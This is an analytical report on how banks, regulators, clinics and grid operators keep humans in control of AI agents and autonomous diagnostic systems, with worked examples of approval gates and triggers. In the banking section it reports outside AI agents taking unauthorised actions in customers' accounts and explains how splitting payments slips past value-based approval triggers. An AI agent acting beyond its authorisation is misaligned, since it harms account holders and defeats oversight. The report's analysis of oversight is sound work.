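Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Its alternative is to have users approve a plan at the start, as in Claude Code's Plan mode, because they tend to care most about the overall strategy. Anthropic also found that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less made the work safer.

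Critics of oversight who don't sell agents share some of this concern. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

None of the places discussed here has passed a law requiring human approval of each step the software takes, which is the kind of law the argument is sound against. Where their statutes require approval, they require it for a decision about a person. An agent handling a loan application might make 40 tool calls to fetch a credit report, read payslips and compare addresses, and then refuse the loan. SB 1120's approach, applied to credit, would require a human to decide on the refusal but not to approve the 40 tool calls.

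Monitoring is also a poor substitute for approval when the output doesn't reveal mistakes. A programmer can often see that an agent has broken a web page and undo the change, but a manager watching a list of 1,000 loan refusals can't tell that one of them rests on a misread payslip. She would have to open the file and check it, as an approval duty would require. Approving a plan in advance has the same weakness, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread the payslip. It would probably not satisfy the British regulator either, since the person must be involved in the individual decision.

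The ICO took a position between the two in October 2026, when it asked for evidence about AI agents. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to decide deliberately how much autonomy an agent has and to set approval thresholds in proportion to what it could do with personal data. The ICO accepts that extra notifications and approval steps may add "friction" for users, but suggests this may be necessary to comply with the law.

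Such a rule could avoid most of Anthropic's objection. If the shop's agent took 500 actions a day and the law required approval only for payments to new bank accounts, a supervisor might see two prompts a day. Testers in Anthropic's study of coding prompts did worse late in a session, which is a reason to ask for approval rarely. But they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so even a targeted rule would need more than a yes-or-no prompt, such as requiring the supervisor to phone the supplier before the payment is sent.

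## How large banks control generative AI and agents

Banks have to satisfy their supervisors as well as obey the law. A supervisor's examiners can inspect how a bank controls its software and press for improvements, even where no law requires a human decision. A bank may therefore keep people in charge of its agents to satisfy the examiners.

American banks already had a routine, called model risk management, for controlling software that makes important estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set it out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance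 on Model Risk Management* (2026), but kept the main steps:

- The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough detail to understand their risks.
- It rates each model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the model is for. Material models get more rigorous treatment.
- It validates the model, generally before first using it, by examining the design and comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened.
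- It arranges "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to force changes.
- It monitors the model afterwards, in case customers, products or markets change.

A bank can complete every step of the routine and still let the model act alone, because the routine governs whether and how the bank uses a model but doesn't require approval for each action. Freddie Mac's mortgage software approved loans by itself after the company had tested it against past defaults.

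The agencies want oversight to rise with materiality, as optimists would expect of a careful buyer. But they define model risk in terms of financial loss and measure a model's exposure by its importance to the bank's business. The resulting ratings can therefore understate harm to customers, as can those in the British survey.

### A gap for agents

The three agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving." They told banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. They also said they would not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they could still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), added that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

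By October, the agencies were questioning banks directly. According to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources, the agencies asked what limits banks placed on agents, how banks approved agents' actions and could shut agents down, and whether people were still involved in key decisions.

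On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its name for AI. The framework includes a section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider how serious and reversible an action is, how independently the system works and what it has permission to do. The OCC's examples of higher-consequence uses include agents that make payments and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

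The April guidance excludes agents as well as simple rule-based software, which isn't a "model" under that guidance even if it can send a million dollars. The OCC now corrects this oddity by telling examiners that a simple agent with authority to start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's AI framework doesn't require banks to keep a person in charge. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists human approval of consequential decisions among the controls banks should consider, but notes that the OCC created no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the wording as largely permissive, with many statements of what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC also told examiners that it supports reasonable adoption of the technology.

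American banks had no model-risk guidance that covered agents for more than six months, and the guidance they have now is advice to examiners. If banks kept strict approval gates during the gap, that would be good evidence that they wanted them. However, banks still knew that examiners could act against unsafe practices and that more guidance was likely.

### An agent that prepares money-laundering files

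American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. Suppose a bank's monitoring software flags a customer who has made nine cash deposits of $9,500 in two weeks. An investigator collects the customer's records, writes up the case and decides whether to report it. The bank wants an agent to do the collecting and writing.

The April guidance covers a statistical model that raises an alert, but not a fixed rule that raises the same alert or the agent that prepares the file. The bank decides to put the agent through all the usual steps anyway.

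It begins by writing down the agent's purpose and what it may do.

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | What the bank allows |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the customer's transactions | The file omits a suspicious payment | The agent acts alone |
| Write the case file | The investigator gets a misleading account | An investigator reviews the file |
| Close the alert | A money launderer keeps the account | Only an investigator can do this |
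| Send a report to the government | An innocent customer comes under suspicion | Only an investigator can do this |
| Freeze the account | The customer can't pay the rent | The agent has no tool for this |

The bank adds the agent to its inventory, listing the person responsible for it, the underlying AI model and the tools it can use. The bank then rates the agent as highly material, even though it can't move money, because the agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others.

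Validators who didn't build the agent test it on 1,000 old alerts, 50 of which investigators originally reported. The agent prepares a new file for each alert, and a fresh group of investigators reads the files and reports only 44 of those 50 cases. The validators check the bank's records for the other six and find that the agent left an important payment out of four of the files. An approval gate would not have revealed this, because an investigator reading a tidy file sees no sign that a payment is missing.

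Even this test is weaker than Freddie Mac's, because Freddie Mac eventually learned which borrowers stopped paying. A bank often never finds out whether a customer was laundering money, so it has to compare the agent's judgement with that of earlier investigators, who may have been wrong. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggests in its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that experts in the subject judge the output where no verified answers exist.

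The validators must also be able to stop the launch, which may be difficult if the head of the department has already promised that the agent will save money. The FSB describes a large bank that held back a machine-learning model for its trading business because tests showed that it didn't consistently beat the existing model. Optimists expect this kind of self-interested caution, although a model with no clear advantage is easy to reject.

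The April guidance lets a bank use a model before validation if it has an urgent business need, as long as it considers extra controls such as tighter limits on use. A bank might well see its need as urgent if a rival has just launched a similar product.

After launch, the bank has a second investigator prepare a sample of files from scratch and compares them with the agent's. It also tracks how often investigators change the agent's work. The FSB draft recommends looking into cases where people always approve an agent's recommendations, which may be rubber-stamping, or override them so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

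A year later, a manager points out that investigators close about 950 of every 1,000 alerts and proposes to let the agent close the obvious ones. The most serious mistakes, the launderers whom the agent wrongly clears, would then be among the cases that nobody reads. The bank could still truthfully say that a person approves every report to the government. Under the April guidance, a new use like this would call for more analysis and a review of existing controls, but each bank decides whether to do that for an agent.

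### Triggers for human approval

In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also strengthened the draft by describing more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, adds that how intensive oversight is should depend on the system's autonomy, its complexity and how well people can explain how it works.

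A trigger is the condition that activates an approval gate. In its June draft, the FSB gave the example of transactions above a certain value, which a bank could require one or two people to approve. It also suggested keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment.

Criminals can get around a trigger based only on value by splitting a large sum into smaller payments. If a bank requires approval above $10,000, a criminal who tricks its agent could have it send $9,000 to each of 40 accounts, a total of $360,000, without anyone seeing an approval request. The bank would also need triggers such as a daily limit or a check on every new recipient.

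The FSB's draft lets firms choose their own triggers for oversight, so a bank could comply with a threshold of $1,000 or $1 million if it could defend the choice. It could also raise the threshold later. The FSB mentions restricting what agents can access until firms are confident the agents are safe, and switching between forms of oversight as performance changes. It agrees with optimists that oversight should rise with the stakes, but it sets no fixed minimum.

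The final guidance also recognises the competitive pressure that sceptics worry about. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its warning about "the risks of not adopting AI such as reduced competitiveness."

The FSB dropped its draft advice to adapt staff controls so that they treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now wants firms to recognise that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for how banks loosen control. A bank might let a new employee approve payments up to $5,000 and raise the limit to $50,000 after two good years, because people's judgement and honesty rarely change overnight. But PYMNTS quotes the FSB as saying that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they get new tools or prompts. Two good years with the old tools may be poor evidence of how an agent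 will behave with new ones.

### Europe, Singapore and Britain

The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, wants people to check AI at several stages of a process, not only at the end. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, gave credit assessments as an example in an interview reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

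Early checks matter because later steps can hide a mistake. Suppose one agent reads an applicant's payslip and records a monthly income of $52,000 instead of $5,200, a second calculates what she can afford, and a third writes the recommendation. The person reading it sees figures that agree with each other. Small error rates also add up. If a process has five steps and each is right 98% of the time, about one case in ten will contain a mistake.

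Merkeviciute also said that more complex models need more human control, but Anthropic's data on agents showed less human involvement in complex tasks.

Her colleague Alain Otaegui asked only for monitoring when he discussed "know your customer" checks, in which a bank confirms who its customers are. He said the technology to automate this work fully already existed, but that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop." Neither official was announcing a binding rule, and they may have had different tasks in mind, since a wrong credit decision and a delayed identity check do different amounts of harm.

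Singapore's central bank, MAS, issued guidelines on AI for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that using AI to draft emails or summarise internal meetings needs only basic policies, while using it for credit decisions or insurance underwriting needs stricter controls. Institutions must consider how much autonomy an AI system has when they assess its risk, and their inventories of these systems should name the people accountable for each one.

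Some of MAS's guidelines take effect in October 2027 and the rest a year later, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. It has worked with the industry on a more specific framework called SAFR, which covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person must get involved and what the firm records. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making SAFR mandatory.

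In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority runs an AI Lab, which the FSB cites as an example of a controlled environment for testing new kinds of AI. Such tests can show how an agent behaves before customers depend on it, but they can't show whether the bank's staff will still read its requests a year later.

### Job cuts and the time left for review

Several large banks have linked AI to plans for a smaller workforce. The Business Times reports that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, assuming AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices, the departments that process transactions and manage risk. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and Nordea planned to cut up to 1,500 jobs. John Waldron of Goldman Sachs called his firm's operations a "human assembly line" well suited to automation, and Jamie Dimon has said AI will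 affect virtually every function at JPMorgan.

The Business Times doesn't report who approves an agent's work at any of these banks, or whether an agent can move customers' money without human involvement. Nordea came closest to a commitment, saying it maintains "appropriate human oversight in critical processes", but Nordea decides which processes are critical and how much oversight is appropriate. The British survey of financial firms is more informative about payments, since fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to initiate them.

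Card payments already move customers' money without a banker's approval. An agent adds a new risk if it chooses the recipient or the amount, or if it releases a payment the bank had held. A bank that says its agents "can't make payments" might still let one release held payments, and releasing the wrong one could send a customer's savings to a thief.

Job cuts don't necessarily remove approval steps, but they can reduce the time people have for them. Suppose the bank with the anti-money-laundering agent once had 100 investigators, who each worked seven and a half hours a day and spent 45 minutes on an alert, so together they handled 1,000 alerts a day. With the agent's files, a careful review takes 15 minutes, so 34 investigators can do the work. If the bank has promised shareholders to keep only 20, each alert gets nine minutes, even though an investigator still signs every file and the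 bank's written policy hasn't changed.

Banks would have good reason to cut human oversight, because McKinsey estimated that staff time for oversight was the largest variable cost of the bank agent. But announced job cuts don't show that banks have reduced oversight. Most of the jobs might involve copying data between systems, and cutting them wouldn't necessarily weaken any check. The Business Times doesn't mention any approval step that a bank has removed in the plans it describes.

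The cuts may also be smaller than the announcements suggest. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation said that predictions that half the workforce would disappear were not coming true. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester Research, saw no productivity boom large enough for companies to be replacing people with AI. Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, said most financial firms were still experimenting and had introduced AI only "in very narrow areas." He was also warning clients that they could be liable if they relied on AI too heavily.

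### Caution or delay

The FSB's June draft contains some evidence that banks are more cautious about using AI where the stakes are higher. The FSB found that banks were quickly adopting AI in operations and risk management but were more careful about using it for core financial decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with customers and markets. It attributed this caution to higher risks and to the difficulty of explaining what AI does.

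Other delays have little to do with the stakes. PYMNTS reports that 95% of large financial firms in one survey had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in data and technology processes. In another survey, only 25% used AI to connect their software systems, and 30% named poor or scattered data as their largest obstacle. A bank whose customer records are spread across six incompatible databases will be slow to give an agent access to them, even if its managers are willing to let the agent act alone.

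Competition is already pushing banks to adopt agents faster, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times. It quotes Michael Woodbridge of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, who said adoption was often "outpacing the ability to put the controls in place." Woodbridge advises on cybersecurity, so he has some interest in saying this, but the regulators' questions suggest they shared his concern. Financial technology companies add to the pressure. Upstart provides its largely automated lending to banks and credit unions, so even a cautious bank can get highly automated lending from a supplier.

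FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, an American bank supervisor, also didn't want to deter banks from using new technology. It asked how to distinguish unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation" in its technology examinations. Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that she said would weaken examiners' powers and leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

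The evidence on large banks therefore supports the optimists' view of where agents will be used first. It doesn't show that people will keep approving high-stakes actions once agents carry them out, because few banks let agents do that yet.

Even a cautious bank also can't control agents that belong to someone else. According to FedScoop, reports of outside AI agents taking unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts alarmed lawmakers. The buyer in these cases is the customer or the company that supplies the agent, and the bank may see only what looks like an ordinary instruction from the account holder. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that agents watching for risk could set off a run on banks. If 50,000 customers' agents read the same rumour and each moved $4,000 in an afternoon, a bank would lose $200 million in deposits through transfers too small to prompt a review. The bank could hold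 the transfers until a person had checked them, but customers who couldn't reach their money might take the delay as confirmation of the rumour.

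## Diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's review

Banks mostly keep agents out of decisions where a mistake would be serious. In medicine, a few AI systems make such decisions alone, within narrow limits. Most of these systems only analyse an image and return a result, so they are simpler than agents. But a clinic that buys one still chooses whether a person must check its work.

The first such system was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised its use without a clinician to interpret the images or the result.

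### From the camera to the referral

Staff at a family doctor's practice can run IDx-DR after four hours of training, even if they have never photographed an eye before. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the procedure they tested:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are clear and show the right area. If they don't, the operator tries again.
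3. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.
4. A second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result.

If the result is "more than mild" disease, the patient needs to see an eye specialist. If not, the usual advice is another check in a year. A patient whose photographs never pass the quality check gets no result and would have to be examined some other way.

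### The 2018 trial

In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten American practices who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. After the practice's staff had used IDx-DR, an expert photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each patient's eyes. Specialists in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's result, and completed the grading for 852 patients.

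| IDx-DR's result | Patients with more than mild disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Photographs not good enough | 10 | 23 |

In the trial, the system detected an estimated 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared an estimated 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both figures differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through.

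Of the 581 people IDx-DR cleared, 25 (about 4%) had disease that needed a specialist's attention. Few of these cases were urgent. The system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed that their sight was in danger.

IDx, which made the system, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx. Another 40 patients had no complete specialist grading. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The trial also excluded people with symptoms such as blurred vision, so it didn't test how well the system works for them.

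IDx-DR looks for only one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. A specialist examining the whole eye might have noticed the others. But specialists also missed many cases in earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, where ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as recommended, so for many patients the alternative to IDx-DR was no examination.

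The maker also accepts contractual liability for the system in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of the field, calls this arrangement exceptional. In the review threshold, it lowers *L*, the clinic's own loss from a mistake, so the clinic has less reason to pay someone to check. Liability also gives the maker more reason to reduce *p*, the chance of a mistake.

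### More eyes, X-rays and skin

Other companies have followed IDx into eye screening. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020, and Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity was 81%. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three studies of a third system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

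Some countries with organised screening programmes keep more human checks. Retinal Physician describes a programme in which people review a random 10% of negative cases, and reports that Singapore uses AI in a semi-automated process. Nobody would otherwise examine the negative cases, so checking a random sample lets a programme estimate how often the AI misses disease without reviewing them all.

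ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that they are normal. It obtained European certification in 2022. The consultancy Hardian Health argues in *Autonomous Radiology AI* that "partial autonomy" would be a better description, since radiologists still read every other X-ray. A hospital starts by running ChestLink on its old X-rays to see which kinds it can safely clear. Staff then check its reports for a time before it works alone, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*.

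ChestLink is useful even though it clears only a minority of X-rays. Oxipit (2022) publicised a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays that found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. If those terms have their usual meaning, ChestLink sent almost every abnormal X-ray to a radiologist, along with nearly two thirds of the normal ones. A Danish study of 1,529 X-rays, reported by AuntMinnie, found that ChestLink could spare radiologists from reading up to 28% of normal X-rays.

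In Britain, Skin Analytics makes DERM, which assesses moles and other skin marks that a family doctor suspects are cancer. Staff photograph the mark with a smartphone that has a special lens. If DERM classes it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If it suspects cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The NHS must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin.

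### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah went beyond AI that reads images and announced a pilot in which an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The agent checks a patient's prescription history and asks medical questions. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that each renewal costs $4 and that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI.

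According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors review the agent's first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, after which the agent handles that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the limit as the first 250 patients. A separate limit for each class would test the agent on every kind of drug, while a single limit could leave it with almost no record on the less common ones.

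In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, for every 1,000 requests, about 65 renewals that a doctor disagreed with would have gone to the pharmacy if no doctor had reviewed them.

The agent wasn't necessarily wrong when a doctor disagreed with it, and the results don't show which patients were harmed or would have been. The doctors also worked with Doctronic and saw the agent's recommendation before judging it, so they may have agreed too readily. Utah has begun an independent review. Even so, 91% is well below what Doctronic reported to the state before the pilot, that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports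 that the AI had reached the same diagnosis in only four out of five of those cases. Planning urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

Some doctors doubt that renewal is as routine as it sounds. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which might help the agent notice such problems. The state's medical board has asked for the pilot to be suspended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

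Doctors were still reviewing every case when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot, so Utah's published results don't yet show what happens when the agent works alone.

### How much clinics use them

By 2023, the FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices. Most help a clinician who still makes the decision. Only a handful, including IDx-DR and EyeArt, give a result without a clinician's review.

American clinics rarely use even these. Researchers counted AI eye exams in the records of 62 healthcare organisations, using a billing code available since 2021. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that 3,440 patients had an AI exam, or 0.09% of those with diabetes. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. More than 80% of the patients who had an AI exam lived in the South, so a few organisations may account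 for much of the use.

These billing records end in 2023 and omit exams that clinics didn't charge for. IDx-DR's maker says more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic can own it and seldom use it.

Other billable AI grew much faster from a tiny base. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* that annual use among 16 million patients rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Three quarters of all use was a single heart test that estimates blood flow from a scan. In Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, claims for AI services rose from 4,135 to 157,956 over the same period, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. These totals are weak evidence of how often AI works without a clinician's review, because they include tests whose results a doctor interprets.

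### What holds clinics back

Hutton reports that the barriers to using AI eye exams are cost, lack of awareness, the difficulty of fitting the exam into a clinic's routine, and the need for FDA approval of the software with particular cameras. Fear of unchecked mistakes isn't among them, so the exams' low use isn't good evidence for the optimists, although we can't tell from billing records what clinicians were thinking.

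A lack of official or professional approval doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. The FDA had authorised IDx-DR years earlier, and *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that the American Diabetes Association's standards of care supported autonomous eye exams from 2020. The maker also accepted liability, which should have removed one reason for doctors to refuse.

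Payment is a more likely problem. Medicare's national rate for the exam was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt. If the camera, software and staff time cost a practice $20,000 a year, it would need about 440 exams to break even. A small practice might not have that many patients with diabetes, even if it trusted the AI.

However, remote exams in which a person reads the photographs rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023, while AI exams stayed flat. Clinics were evidently willing to photograph more eyes, so the cost of a camera can't be the whole explanation. Some clinics may have preferred a human reader, or already owned cameras that the AI's approval didn't cover.

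An autonomous exam can reach many more patients when it fits easily into a visit. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* says that AI raised eye-screening rates among young people with diabetes from 49% to 95%. The patients got a result in ten minutes instead of visiting an eye doctor. One of the first clinic groups to adopt such a system told KFF Health News that it valued the immediate results and how little training the system required.

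### What a second reader adds

NICE's review of DERM shows that adding a human reviewer can catch more skin cancers but also lead to fewer discharges. If DERM alone detects 95% of skin cancers, a health professional's review could raise that to about 98%, according to an estimate NICE cites. In a study at two NHS trusts, human reviewers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge.

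Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 people and 600 of them have cancer, the same 6% rate as among all urgent NHS referrals for suspected skin cancer. If it correctly clears 70% of the people without cancer, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 | 12 |
| People discharged | About 6,600 | 3,300 to 4,000 |
| Cost of the human reviews, at £17 each | None | About £112,000 |

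The reviewer finds 18 more cancers at a cost of about £6,200 each. That may be well worth paying to catch a dangerous melanoma. But for every extra cancer found, the reviewer also keeps 150 to 180 more people on the urgent pathway, and they all need appointments. In 2021, a national review counted only 659 NHS consultant dermatologists in England and 159 vacant posts. If healthy people fill the urgent clinics, people with painful skin diseases may wait longer.

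These figures come from different studies, so the true trade-off could be better or worse. They still show why a doctor's review can catch more mistakes without improving care overall. The benefit depends on how many correct decisions the reviewer reverses as well as how many wrong ones, as in Freddie Mac's test of its underwriters.

Supporters of review can point out that a dermatologist who sees the patient can check the rest of the skin and diagnose conditions that DERM doesn't recognise. The clinical experts who advised NICE agreed that full-body checks could find more, but said that staff shortages made them impractical. In one study, dermatologists who saw patients in person detected slightly fewer cancers than DERM (93.8% against 96.0%), but correctly cleared far more of the people without cancer (77.4% against 45.0%). Replacing in-person appointments with DERM could therefore send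 many more healthy people for further tests.

Some patients also want a doctor for reassurance. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred to have a suspicious mark examined in person, and worried that people cleared by AI alone would distrust the result and go back to their family doctor. That would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

### Stakes or accuracy?

All four systems act alone on only part of the task and leave the rest to clinicians.

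| System | What it can decide alone | What goes to a clinician | When a mistake might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | The patient doesn't need a specialist | Suspected disease | At the next yearly check |
| ChestLink | The X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | If the patient's symptoms continue |
| DERM | The mark is benign | Suspected cancer or pre-cancer | If the patient notices a change and returns |
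| Doctronic, after the first reviews | The patient can have more of the same drug | Cases the AI finds uncertain | At the next renewal, after 30 to 90 days |

These limits reduce risk, but they don't make the stakes low. With the three imaging systems, a clinician sees the false alarms and can correct them, but nobody checks the patients whose disease the AI missed. Missed disease is usually the more dangerous mistake. A later visit may come too late for a melanoma, and many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye check. In Utah, the next renewal may go to the same AI, which could miss the same problem again.

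Measured accuracy explains the rules better than the stakes do. ChestLink has to perform accurately on a hospital's own X-rays before it works alone, and Utah's doctors are supposed to stop reviewing every renewal once they have reviewed enough of them. NICE requires human review for people with black or brown skin because there is too little evidence of DERM's accuracy for them. DERM may discharge other patients without that review, even though a missed cancer would be just as serious for them.

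Utah also sorts drugs by stakes. However well the AI performs on other prescriptions, the state excludes painkillers and ADHD drugs, which people may misuse. This is closer to what optimists expect, but a state government helped set the limit, so it isn't clear that Doctronic would have chosen it.

A shortage of clinicians is the main reason for giving these systems any autonomy. NICE considered DERM because dermatologists couldn't keep up with referrals, and Utah hopes to relieve overworked doctors. When qualified reviewers are scarce, each check takes a clinician away from another patient, so the risk must be higher to justify a check, even though the harm from a mistake stays the same.

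The remaining human checks may not last. Health professionals interviewed about DERM found human review reassuring, but accepted that the NHS could eventually remove it if the evidence was good enough. In June 2026, DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, introduced DERM Zero, which assesses skin autonomously on an ordinary smartphone and could be used in pharmacies, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026). The evidence NICE reviewed came from photographs taken with a special lens, so the new version will need its own evidence.

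## AI in power, water and other infrastructure

Infrastructure operators have never had a person approve every action. Simple controllers already open valves and switch equipment by fixed rules. Optimists expect these operators, like banks and hospitals, to keep people in charge because the stakes are high. One mistake could cut off electricity or water for a whole region. The newer question is whether operators will let AI only advise staff, or also schedule work or control machines directly.

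### Advice and paperwork on the grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's power grid, chose to pilot AI agents on requests to take lines or generators out of service for maintenance. Its staff check every request because wrong details can cause problems on the live grid. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that a tool called Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, works out which parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps. Operators make the final decision.

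The supplier, OATI, makes Genie sound more autonomous. Its *Under the Hood of CAISO’s AI Outage Management Pilot* promotes Genie as a tool that "automates complex, multi-step tasks". Both descriptions can be true if Genie does the checks itself and an operator accepts or rejects the result. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* reports that staff tested its four agents one at a time, because AI can make things up, and that they aimed to have the pilot available by December 2025.

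PJM, which coordinates the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses AI for work further from live operations. To connect a new power plant, a company must send PJM an application that can run to 6,000 pages. A tool called HyperQ checks these applications for errors in minutes, a job that normally takes weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. Google paid for that article, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes HyperQ.

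PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) announced that 715 of 811 proposed projects had qualified for further study. PJM is still evaluating the AI tool HyperQ and doesn't say whether it influenced which 96 dropped out. HyperQ could overlook a missing document or wrongly flag a good application, but neither mistake would cause a blackout. In the first case, the project still faces a study lasting one to two years before it can connect. In the second, the developer may lose time.

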